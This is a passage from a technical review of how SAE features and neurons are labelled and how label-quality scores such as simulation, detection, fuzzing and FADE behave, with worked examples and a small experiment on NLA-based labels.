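The researchers compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. On four networks, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 for the captioning model alone. The gain was 0.08 on one network and 0.01 on another. The researchers describe this comparison as a sanity check, not direct evidence that the labels are reliable.

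In the invented example, $\lambda = 0.2$ would give the label "final", values between about 0.70 and 0.91 would give "market", and higher values would give "Redbubble". Changing $\lambda$ alone is therefore enough to produce all three labels. MILAN's value suits ranking whole phrases, but there is no reason to expect it to suit single words.

### How the controls shape the label

The choice of controls matters as much as the formula. Suppose the 200 controls came from business news instead of a random mix of text, and "market" appeared in 58 of them instead of 12. With the same active descriptions, the standardised score for "market" would drop from 5.7 to 0.2, and "Redbubble" would rank first with an unchanged score of 2.1.

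FALCON, which Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) presented in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, chooses its controls with particular care. For each image that strongly activates a feature, it crops the image to the active region and finds the five best-matching captions in a collection of about 400 million. It extracts nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives, and discards stop words and generic terms like "photo". Each remaining word gets the score

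$$\text{Score}(w) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q \in T}\max_p C^w_{q,p}$$

where $T$ is the set of images and $C^w_{q,p}$ is the similarity between image $q$ and caption $p$ if the caption contains $w$, and zero otherwise. This is a count in which each image adds a similarity instead of one. FALCON keeps words that score above 0.08.

The controls are images on which the feature is weak but the rest of the network's final activation closely matches the average for the strongly activating images. FALCON removes from the label any word it also extracts from the controls. For one feature, the top two words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30), followed by "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded", with scores from 0.29 to 0.16. The controls included other white dogs, so FALCON removed "white" and "dog" and kept the rest.

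A komondor is a white dog with a corded coat, so the deleted words were true of the images, but they did not distinguish those images from the controls. With random images as controls, "dog" would probably not have been deleted. Using near misses as controls helps identify what is distinctive about a feature, but the resulting label can omit the feature's general category.

For generated descriptions, the equivalent would be to choose control positions where the target feature is inactive but the other features are similarly active. This would deal with the earlier problem of a feature that is merely more active in chats, since most of its controls would also come from chats. It couldn't separate two features that are always active together, because no suitable controls would exist.

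In a crowd study, FALCON's top five words had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84. Participants judged whether the words suited the images, which is an easier test than whether the words are specific to the feature. FALCON also needs more than ten strongly activating images per feature, and only about 20% of features had that many. *CoSy* (2024), which compares methods for labelling neurons, could apply FALCON only to layers 2 to 4 of ResNet-18, a small image classifier.

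Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, show that a label can be too broad when the data contain too few near misses. Their method starts with a weighted mixture of every token in a language model's vocabulary, rather than with word counts, and gradually adjusts the weights until one token best predicts where the feature is active. They tested it on artificial features whose correct labels they knew. For a feature active on mammals, the method returned "animal", because the data contained few non-mammal animals and the broader label therefore made few mistakes. When they added more non-mammal animals, it returned "mamm", the start of "mammal".

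Even an almost perfect score against controls can mislead. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues searched about 2 million Wikipedia categories for labels that fitted a neuron's active images but not its inactive ones. They scored each label by coverage, the share of all images it classified correctly, and then tested the labels on new images from Google.

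| Label | Coverage | New images of the label that activated the neuron | Other new images that activated it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| crosswalk | 0.994 | 89% | 29% |
| road | 0.984 | 100% | 74% |
| plank and casserole | 0.998 | 4% | 4% |

The label with the highest coverage here was the worst. This may be because a label's coverage rises with each inactive image it excludes. If a neuron has 10 active images and 990 inactive ones, a label that fits nothing has a coverage of 0.99. "Road" has a different problem. It is far too narrow, because the neuron responds to most of the other images as well as to roads.

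### Deciding what counts as the same word

Somebody has to decide whether "market", "markets" and "marketplace" are one word or three before applying any of these formulas. If the 60 active descriptions and 12 controls were split equally among three synonyms, each synonym would have a standardised score of only 3.0, compared with 5.7 for all three together. A feature that the verbalizer describes in varied language is therefore at a disadvantage to one it always describes with the same word.

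Simple string matching can also merge words that should be counted separately, since a search for "market" also matches "supermarket" and "marketing". It works best when the words are few and known in advance, as when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched NLA descriptions for the names of languages. Reducing words to a common stem helps with plurals and verb endings, but it removes evidence about features that respond to a particular spelling, such as the "coff" feature in Llama 3.1 8B.

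Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate procedure in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*. They wanted a vocabulary of recurring patterns in fiction to help them find SAE features in a model trained to write novels. A language model proposed short labels for 3,600 generated samples. The researchers removed differences in spelling, capitalisation and formatting, then grouped labels with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). A language model merged the duplicates within each group, which left 1,632 labels.

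Merging terms into broader groups makes the labels less specific. Mondal and colleagues put "Turkish coffee", "white tea" and "flavored tea" in a group called "Beverage", so that was the closest label available for any BERT neuron that responded only to coffee.

Concepts that need several words are also hard to label. One of FALCON's features responds to emergency vehicles seen from the side, but its label is only the pair "ambulance" and "side". Neither word is enough alone, and a reader has to guess how they are related. Counting two- and three-word phrases as well as single words helps, but each phrase is rarer than its parts, so the standard error is larger. Dalal and colleagues allow combinations such as "teapot and saucepan", which require both concepts to be in the image but don't require the words to be adjacent.

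### Frequency bias

Counting also tends to favour some kinds of feature content over others, which Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call frequency bias in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*. They model a text as having one topic, which changes slowly, and a local linguistic pattern at every word. A 100-word text therefore has about 100 local patterns for each topic. If a feature responds to both, the passages that activate it most are likely to share a phrase, and an explanation based on them will describe the phrase and omit the topic.

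In experiments on Mistral 7B, a small open model, the top passages for one feature all contained "again", and those for another all contained "criteria".

Generated descriptions could have the same bias. NLA descriptions usually name the current token and tend to do so in the same words, but they may express a single topic as "retail", "shopping" or "e-commerce". Counting words would then favour the token over the topic. Nobody has measured how large this effect is for NLA descriptions.

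Wu and colleagues' remedy is to stop extracting words from passages. They take a fixed vocabulary and score each word $w$ directly against the feature's vector $d$, using the word's output embedding, the vector with which the model scores that word as a possible next token. The simplest such method, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls VocabProj, picks the words with the largest dot products. But some words have large dot products with almost every feature. Wu and colleagues therefore choose a set of words $S$ that maximises

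$$\sum_{w \in S} p(w \mid d)\,\ln p(d \mid w)$$

Here $p(w \mid d)$ compares the word with other words for the same feature, and $p(d \mid w)$ compares the feature with other features for the same word. A word that suits every feature has a low $p(d \mid w)$. This resembles MILAN's use of $p(d)$, because both take their baseline from other features rather than from positions where the target feature is inactive.

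Taken literally, the formula gives a word with almost no connection to the feature a score close to zero, which is the maximum because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Replacing $\ln p(d \mid w)$ with $\ln\big(p(d \mid w)/p(d)\big)$ would fix this. The result would be PMI multiplied by frequency, one of the scores that produced "market".

A GPT-4o model summarised each set of words or passages, and a second run judged whether the set fitted the summary. The percentages show how many features passed:

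| Source of the explanation | Features active in the validation texts | All features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most activating passages | 59% | 23% |
| The same passages with less important words masked | 39% | 15% |
| Fixed vocabulary with mutual information | 67% | 67% |

The gap in the last column is large mainly because only about 39% of the features were active in the validation texts, and a method based on passages can't explain the others. The fairer comparison is 67% against 59%, but it only measures whether the words form a coherent group, not whether the feature responds to the topic they suggest.

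Wu and colleagues have some evidence that their labels are useful for controlling outputs. They strengthened features with safety-related labels while attackers tried to make the model answer harmful requests. The attacks' success rate fell from 81.6% to 73.2% when they used their own labels, but barely fell when they used labels from passages.

Still, some features do respond to a particular word. *SAEVerbalizer* describes one whose most strongly activating token is always "forever". A method designed to prefer topics would correct for a bias that doesn't exist for such a feature.

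### Asking a language model for a summary

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, labels the "forever" feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states". A language model wrote that label after reading examples that activate the feature. Another feature, whose top token is always "lively", has the label "energetic social activities and atmospheres". A word count over the same examples would have found "forever" and "lively".

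Unlike a word count, a language model summarising the descriptions can recognise that "shop", "store" and "retail" belong together, combine "ambulance" and "side" into a sensible phrase, and leave out "final" without being given a list of words to ignore. But it can also generalise beyond the evidence or add an idea that appears in none of the descriptions, and its label doesn't show how many descriptions support it, as a count would.

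*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by treating the summary as a set of guesses. In its method for image networks, Describe-and-Dissect, a captioning model describes the images that most activate a neuron, and GPT-3.5 writes five candidate labels for what most of the captions share. GPT-3.5 receives no captions of images that leave the neuron inactive, so at this stage it could choose something common to all images.

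The researchers then test the candidates by using an image generator to make ten new pictures for each and ranking all 50 by how strongly they activate the neuron. The candidate whose pictures rank highest wins, with an adjustment for how closely they resemble the original images. In a crowd study, people chose the resulting label as best more than twice as often as the label from the strongest competing method. However, the test can only select from the five candidates, so it can't recover a concept that GPT-3.5 missed.

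More recent work summarises NLA descriptions directly. *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* introduces baez, a tool that gives a language model the descriptions together with the feature's activation at each position, on a scale from 1 to 10. The model can then give more weight to descriptions from positions where the feature activates strongly.

Summaries and counts can also be combined. A language model could propose a label such as "online shopping" after reading some of the descriptions, then answer yes or no to whether that label fits each remaining description, with the active and control descriptions mixed and unmarked. The yes answers would go into the same formulas as the word counts. This would merge synonyms while still showing how much evidence supports the label. Mondal and colleagues use a similar yes/no step, but without controls. As a rough guide to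 the error rate, 76% of their model's yes answers on 690 reviews matched a human's, and the model said yes in 94% of the cases where the human did.

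## What do the different correlation scores measure?

A count shows how many descriptions support a label. Researchers have separate scores for how well the label predicts when the feature is active and for whether the texts behind the label are alike enough for one label to cover them all. The names of these scores are easy to confuse. "Correlation" sometimes means similarity between pieces of text and sometimes means agreement between predicted and real activations, and at least two different calculations are called "simulation score".

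### Agreement among texts

The developer of baez, the tool that summarises NLA descriptions, proposed a "correlation score" in 2026 that involves no label at all. It measures how alike the texts around a feature's strongest activations are. Take the $n$ passages that activate the feature most and find the token in each where the activation peaks. Cut out a window $w_i$ of tokens at fixed positions relative to that peak, and use a sentence-embedding model $E$ to convert the window into a vector. The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of windows:

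$$C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(E(w_i), E(w_j)\big)$$

The position of the window determines what the score measures. A window that ends at the peak gives an input score, which is high if the feature responds to similar words each time. A window that starts just after the peak gives an output score, which would be high, for example, for a feature that is active just before the names of capital cities. A window that covers both sides gives a cross score.

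The developer suggested using these scores to decide how much effort each feature deserves:

1. If the input or output score reaches a threshold, a cheap method writes the label, such as a token counter or a small language model.
2. If both fall short but the cross score reaches the threshold, a large language model writes it.
3. If the cross score falls short too, a person writes it, with the help of NLA descriptions where they exist.

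The idea is reasonable because a token counter would probably handle the "coff" feature in Llama 3.1 8B better than a large model looking for a topic. But the developer presented the scheme as untested and gave no value for the threshold.

Choosing one would be difficult, because unrelated texts can have a similarity well above zero. Suppose three windows have pairwise similarities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, which average 0.60. That average shows the windows are unusually alike if random windows average 0.10, but it means little if random windows average 0.55. As with word counts, the baseline should come from the same kind of text.

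The average can also hide distinct groups of passages. Suppose a feature is active on five passages about cricket and five about tax, with a similarity of 0.9 within each topic and 0.2 between topics. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are within a topic and 25 are between topics, so the score is 0.51. The scheme might send the feature to a person, even though clustering the windows would make the label "cricket or tax" easy to find.

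One could apply the same formula to generated descriptions instead of windows. But NLA descriptions share a template, so even descriptions of unrelated activations would look similar. Only the amount by which the score exceeds that of the control descriptions would be informative.

### Simulation scoring

Simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced along with their GPT-4 labels, tests the label itself. A language model reads the label and a text, then predicts how active the feature will be at each token. If $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$ and $s_i$ is the predicted one, the score is their Pearson correlation:

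$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so the model can predict on a scale from 0 to 10 whatever the feature's real range is.

A label that is too broad can score very well on this test. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" leaves out the second condition. Simulation scoring normally mixes the passages that activate the feature most with random passages. Nearly every "stop" in the most activating passages follows "don't" or "won't", and the random passages rarely contain "stop", so the test includes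 few cases where the label is wrong.

Suppose the test passages contain 10,000 tokens and the feature is active on 50 of them. The broad label predicts those 50 and two others. If activity is either on or off, the correlation is 0.98. In ordinary text where only one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't", the same label would have a correlation of about 0.32.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 ways of scoring a label and found that the problem comes mainly from the choice of texts, not from the correlation formula. It starts with a neuron that is active on pets and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of active images that fit the label. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate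 the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature that responds to pets, the label "animal" would score as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" would score as well as "pet" on precision. Researchers commonly show people a feature's most activating examples and ask whether the label fits them, which measures only recall.

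Oikarinen and colleagues then made correct labels either too narrow, by randomly removing half of the cases they covered, or too broad, by adding extra cases. A good metric should give a lower score after either change. Only Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Correlation failed when they calculated it on the usual mixture of top and random examples.

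Simulation scoring on representative text would therefore be a much better test. But most SAE features are active so rarely that the model would have to process a great deal of text to reach a useful number of active tokens.

### Predicting ranks

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) use the name "simulation score" for a different calculation in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They sort the documents where the feature is active into quantile bins by its highest activation in each document, and put inactive documents in a separate bin. A language model reads the label and guesses the bin for each of 50 documents. The score is the Spearman correlation (a Pearson correlation calculated on ranks) between the guessed and true bins.

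They wanted a detector of AI-written text that uses only features with reliable labels, so they tried keeping only features that scored above 0.7. They generated each label from ten documents from across the bins.

This tests the whole range of activation strengths, but a label may pass without predicting strength. Suppose the 50 documents come equally from four active bins and one inactive bin. A label scores 0.71 if it perfectly separates active from inactive documents but leads the model to put every active document in the same bin. With ten active bins of equal size and one inactive bin, it would score 0.50, so a threshold of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing the number of bins.

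### Detection, fuzzing and the embedding gap

In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and a set of passages, and decides which passages activate the feature, regardless of how strongly. Suppose there are ten active and ten inactive passages, and the label is "coffee". The model picks eight of the active passages and three of the inactive ones. It is right about 15 of the 20, so the score is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and precision is 8/11, or 0.73. If the label were "English text", the model might pick all 20 passages, which would give perfect recall but a detection score of only 0.5.

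With only 20 passages, the 0.75 is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.10. The equal mix of active and inactive passages also makes the label look more useful than it is. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data, which would be at most 1,000 in a million passages. At the error rates in the example, the model would correctly flag 800 of those 1,000 and wrongly flag about 300,000 inactive passages, so its precision would be about 0.3%.

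A similar score is a language model's estimate of the percentage of active passages that fit the label, minus its estimate for the inactive passages. One developer adopted it because GPT-4 kept writing labels like "Coherent, factual English sentences". Such a label fits nearly everything in both groups, so it scores close to zero.

In fuzzing, the language model reads a passage in which some tokens are marked and decides whether they are the tokens that the label describes. EleutherAI's original version used 70 active passages per feature, with the active tokens marked in 50 and randomly chosen inactive tokens marked in the other 20. Unlike detection, which tests whether a label identifies the right passages, fuzzing tests whether it identifies the right tokens within them.

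The embedding gap is the label's average cosine similarity to the active passages minus its average similarity to the inactive ones. An embedding model converts the label and the passages into vectors, so no language model has to judge each passage. The gap's size is hard to interpret because it depends on the embedding model. A gap of 0.02, at the upper end of what the developer of baez found in a trial on 40 features, could reflect near-perfect separation if the similarities barely vary, or noise if they vary a lot. Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating an AUC, the chance that a random active passage is more similar to the label than a random inactive one.

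By one estimate, scoring 100,000 features would cost about 50 dollars with embeddings, 600 to 700 dollars with detection or fuzzing, and at least 3,600 dollars with simulation.

The cheaper scores don't always agree with simulation. Across 800 labels for features in Gemma 2 9B, the Spearman correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection and 0.28 for embedding. Four of the features for which the scores disagreed most show why:

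| Label, shortened | Higher score | Lower score | Reason for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbs that link a subject to more information | Fuzzing, 0.90 | Detection, 0.43 | The label describes the right words but is vague about their context |
| URLs with query parameters | Fuzzing, 0.97 | Simulation, 0.19 | A URL is easy to recognise, but the label doesn't say which part of it is active |
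| Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation, 0.73 | Embedding, 0.43 | The label identifies "plus", but sentences containing "plus" can be about anything |
| Words for movement or progression | Embedding, 0.74 | Simulation, 0.04 | The passages involve movement, but the label leads to the wrong words |

People who rated 81 labels against individual passages agreed most with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59) and embedding (0.32). This is some evidence for fuzzing, but judging a label against one passage at a time is not a good way to notice that the label is too broad.

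To test a label based on generated descriptions, researchers have to leave out every passage the verbalizer described for the feature, including the controls if the aggregation step used them.

### FADE

A label can fail in several ways, so Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, calculate four scores for each one.

| Score | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Clarity | Whether texts written to fit the label activate the feature |
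| Responsiveness | Whether natural texts that fit the label activate it more than those that don't |
| Purity | Whether the natural texts that activate it most fit the label |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's strength makes the model write about the label's subject |

For clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with those on natural text. The score is

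$$G = |2\,\text{AUC} - 1|$$

where AUC is the chance that a written text activates the feature more than a natural one. Perfect separation scores 1 and no separation scores 0. The absolute value lets a neuron express a concept through low activations as well as high ones. As printed, the formula counts a tie as a loss, so a feature that was inactive on every text would score a perfect 1. Counting ties as half a win would fix this.

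Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the label's concept, from 0 to 2, and the researchers discard texts rated 1 as uncertain. Purity uses the same ratings but calculates average precision. To do this, the researchers rank the texts from strongest to weakest activation, compute the precision at each text that fits the label, and average the results.

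Clarity and purity can be very different for the same label. Puri and colleagues examined a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its label was just "belt". Most texts written about belts don't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the label is close to the real concept.

Responsiveness can also be high when a label covers only half of what a feature responds to. Suppose 50 of 500 natural texts activate the feature equally strongly, and the label fits 25 of those and none of the other texts. Responsiveness is 0.95, because the texts that fit the label are nearly always more active than the rest. Purity is about 0.5, because half of the active texts don't fit the label.

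Faithfulness involves steering. The model continues 50 natural texts with the feature multiplied by various factors between -50 and 50 (for SAE features, the factors multiply the highest activation seen in the data). If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any factor, the score is

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\,0)}{1 - R_0}$$

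For example, a rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.18/0.90, or 0.20. Taking the best of several factors makes the score slightly too high, because the highest share will partly reflect chance. The formula also doesn't capture the effect of a feature that only suppresses a concept.

FADE found that a high simulation score doesn't rule out low purity. Puri and colleagues examined published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model whose training had favoured labels with high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and their purity was worse. Many of these labels probably described one thing the neuron responded to correctly but missed others.

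They also compared four ways of labelling SAE features in Gemma 2 2B:

| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activating examples, with the researchers' own prompt | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Neuronpedia's published labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Vocabulary the feature promotes most | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

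TF-IDF is a standard formula that gives a word a high score if it is common in the chosen texts but rare elsewhere. Here it used 15 activating passages per feature, and its results were roughly comparable to those of the published labels, which a language model wrote. This is encouraging for using word counts, although the counts came from the passages themselves and not from generated descriptions. Labels based on promoted vocabulary had the best faithfulness and the worst clarity, which makes sense because they contain no information about what activates the feature.

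SAE features had higher purity than the model's neurons (0.69 compared with 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 compared with 0.67). Clarity fell further, to 0.46, in an SAE with four times as many features. The researchers suspect that larger SAEs split concepts more finely, which makes each feature harder to describe precisely.

### How the test texts change the score

Random inactive passages usually make a test too easy because they include few near misses, such as a "stop" that doesn't follow "don't" or "won't".

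Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much this matters. They took 100 random SAE features from each of eight models, had one language model write labels, and had another predict whether passages activated the feature. They first used random inactive passages, then harder ones in which the feature was inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction was active. The AUC fell for every model:

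| Model | Random negatives | Harder negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The labels for Gemma and Llama looked clearly better than those for GPT-2 when the negatives were random, but the difference disappeared with harder negatives. The extra accuracy for the larger models seems to have come from recognising the general subject rather than identifying the specific feature.

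For the "coff" feature, good negatives would be passages about espresso or lattes that don't contain the token "coff", because the label "coffee" would wrongly predict that the feature is active on them. Passages about coffins reveal the same mistake in the label, but they are positives, and a test includes them only if it samples enough of the feature's range.

Testing only the strongest activations can also make an incomplete label look good. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples concern buffers that separate or protect things. The label based on those examples scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection when tested across the whole range of activations. A label based on examples from the whole range also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and scored 0.95 and 0.93. For a food feature, the label from the strongest examples did better, scoring 0.89 on both tests. Examples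 from the whole range produced a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. In general, both kinds of label were less accurate on passages where the feature was only weakly active.

The sampling affects purity differently, by setting the score a label would get by chance. If activations had nothing to do with a label, its average precision would be roughly the share of sampled texts that fit it, which is about 0.05 for a label that fits 5% of them and 0.60 for one that fits 60%. A broad label like "formal writing" therefore has a large advantage over a narrow one like "tax law". Puri and colleagues take 50 of their 500 texts from the strongest activations and the rest from four bands across the whole range, and a different mix would change the purity of many labels.

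Even with the sampling method fixed, the score for a particular feature can be very unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeatedly scored the same features while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and around 0 if the scores are no more alike for the same feature than for different ones. These are the results for Pythia-160M, a small open model:

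| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of activating examples | -0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | -0.01 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Some of the variation between collections may reflect real differences in how a feature behaves, for example in computer code and in news articles. But that doesn't explain the variation between random draws from the same collection. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as they would by chance.

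Fuzzing was the most consistent score across draws but by far the least consistent when only the label's wording changed, which is a bad sign for a test of meaning. This weakens the argument from human ratings in favour of fuzzing, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different models and test procedures.

Averages over many features were much steadier. The average detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Showing that one labelling method outperforms another is therefore easier than showing that a particular label is good.

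Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws and treating the results with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. They found that comparing the labels from different runs couldn't replace repeated scoring, because the labels remained similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot.

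## How do labels from generated descriptions compare with other labels?

The most direct comparison is a small experiment from 2026. The developer of baez, the tool that summarises NLA descriptions, compared its labels for 40 features with labels made from activating examples. The two methods did about equally well, but neither did much better than guessing.

### The baez experiment

The features came from an SAE with roughly 262,000 features for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, the same layer that the released NLA for that model describes. In *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, the developer chose 40 features at random from those with at least 15 activating examples. For each feature, the developer used the five examples that activated it most to write the label and the next ten to test the label.

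The baez procedure had four steps:

1. Cut off each of the five examples at the token where the feature was most active.
2. Run Gemma on the shortened text and record the layer 41 activation at its last token.
3. Have the NLA's verbalizer describe that activation.
4. Give Claude Sonnet 4.5 the five descriptions, each with the feature's activation on a scale from 1 to 10, and ask for one label.

A variant called baez_last used only the final paragraph of each description. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote labels directly from the same five examples, using a version of EleutherAI's method.

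The developer scored all 120 labels on detection, fuzzing and the embedding gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged detection and fuzzing by reading each label with 20 passages, some from the feature's test examples and the rest from passages that activate other features. All three methods had average scores close to chance. The average embedding gaps were only about 0.01 to 0.02, and about 40% of each method's labels had a negative gap, meaning they were more similar to the inactive passages than to the active ones.

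With 40 features, that is about 16 negative gaps and 24 positive ones. If each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, 24 or more would be positive about 13% of the time. So the embedding results are also compatible with labels that contain no information about the features.

Hard negatives can't explain this result, because the inactive passages were random examples from other features. A label that identified only the general subject should therefore have done fairly well.

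### The Redbubble feature

The developer looked for features whose two labels differed most in meaning, and examined feature 62551 in detail. The baez label was "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns". The label from the examples was about parts of the word "Redbubble", or common function words, in instructions for using the Redbubble online shop.

The three strongest examples were indeed about Redbubble, with advice on opening a shop there and earning money from it. The fourth looked like the FAQ page of a site that sells honey. This fits the baez label better, although both methods had the honey example to work from. Neither label fits lower-ranked examples such as the seventh, a release note about bug fixes, and the eighth, an encyclopedia-style article about Veerappan, an Indian forest bandit.

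The honey example is very weak evidence that descriptions help a summariser generalise, because it is only one example. The bandit and the bug fixes suggest that the feature responds either to several unrelated things or to something other than the topic. In both cases, "e-commerce" is just a broader version of the guess "Redbubble".

The labels from examples were usually concrete, such as "currency symbols", "Cyrillic verb suffixes" and "symlink references", while the baez labels tended to describe syntax, such as "incomplete syntactic structures", "opening delimiters" and "truncated phrases requiring completion".

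The verbalizer's template probably explains much of this. *some observations about nla explanations*, the analysis of 40,000 descriptions from the Gemma 3 12B NLA, quotes one that describes the final token "problematic" as ending a clause and requiring a noun phrase. Almost any activation could get a description like this, because Gemma processes text from left to right and the activation at a token contains nothing from later in the passage. A summariser given five such descriptions can reasonably label the feature as incomplete phrases. Control descriptions would have exposed the mistake, but baez doesn't use any.

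In the same analysis, the open models' descriptions mostly covered surface properties of the text. The experimenter thought the published descriptions from Claude models were much better, perhaps because the verbalizers were more capable or because Anthropic trained them with a different algorithm. Labels from a better verbalizer might focus less on syntax, but the baez experiment used only one verbalizer.

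### Why did both methods score so badly?

Some of the possible causes apply only to baez. The verbalizer describes the whole activation, so its descriptions may be about features other than the one being labelled. The developer also notes that layer 41 is about two-thirds of the way through the network, where the activation may no longer closely reflect the input tokens. But neither problem affects the labels that Claude wrote from the examples, and those did no better.

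Both methods had only five examples per feature, compared with 40 in Paulo and colleagues' method. The developer thinks the main problem was that these were the five strongest examples while the test used weaker ones, and now considers the split inadequate. This explanation is plausible for rare features, whose activations may drop quickly after the first few examples. It is less convincing for common features, because if a feature is active thousands of times, its sixth to fifteenth strongest examples are still near the top.

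The features themselves may be a bigger problem. *SAEVerbalizer* reports a manual check of 200 random features from the same family of SAEs, at layer 31 of the same model. For 155 features, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the 200 features had both a clear pattern and a correct label.

If layer 41 is similar, only about nine of the 40 features in the baez experiment had a pattern that anyone could have found in the examples. Suppose that the labels for those nine scored 0.80 on detection and the rest scored 0.50. The average would be 0.57, which looks close to chance even though the method worked well wherever it could. An average over 40 features hides this difference, so scores for the coherent features alone would be much more informative. (Choosing them by the coherence of their examples would give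 some advantage to labels made from examples.)

The scorer could also be at fault. One way to check would be to run labels of known quality through the same test, such as a correct label for a feature that is active only on one word, but the experiment did not do this. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes the more general point that when a test depends on a written label, it is difficult to separate the quality of the label and the scorer from how interpretable the feature is.

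Finally, the sample was small. Each method's average detection score came from 800 judgements. If these were independent, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a real advantage of four points could easily be missed. The true uncertainty is larger because judgements about the same label are not independent.

The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of label are equally accurate. If most of the features had no describable pattern, a better method had little chance to score higher. The experiment also couldn't detect whether a label correctly described a feature's effect on the model's output, because none of the three scores involves steering.

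### Describing the feature's own direction

Aggregating descriptions is necessary because an activation mixes many features. A more direct approach is to give the verbalizer the feature's decoder direction, which contains only that feature, and use the single description it generates as the label.

In *Self-explaining SAE features* (2024), Kharlapenko and colleagues tried this without training a verbalizer. They asked a model a question like "What does X mean?" and replaced its activation at X with the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a constant. They found the answers comparable to Neuronpedia's labels at the time, but acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fully fair because those labels came from the relatively weak GPT-3.5. They weren't confident that anyone should prefer their method, but it is cheaper and needs no activating examples.

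Choosing the constant is a major difficulty. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for event listeners, pieces of code that run when something happens, such as a mouse click. With a constant of 1, an untrained model described the feature as a small mound of earth. With 2, it described a device that detects and reports an event, which is at least related. With 3, it described a formal meeting. All three descriptions were fluent, so a reader could not tell from the text which one to trust.

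An NLA's verbalizer has learned to describe activations, but not decoder directions. Lin and Chanin (2026) gave it some decoder directions anyway, and it produced passable descriptions for some features. In their post on Neuronpedia's blog, they called the trial "super unscientific" and said they had no idea why it sometimes worked.

They also added three scores to Neuronpedia that use an NLA to check an existing label:

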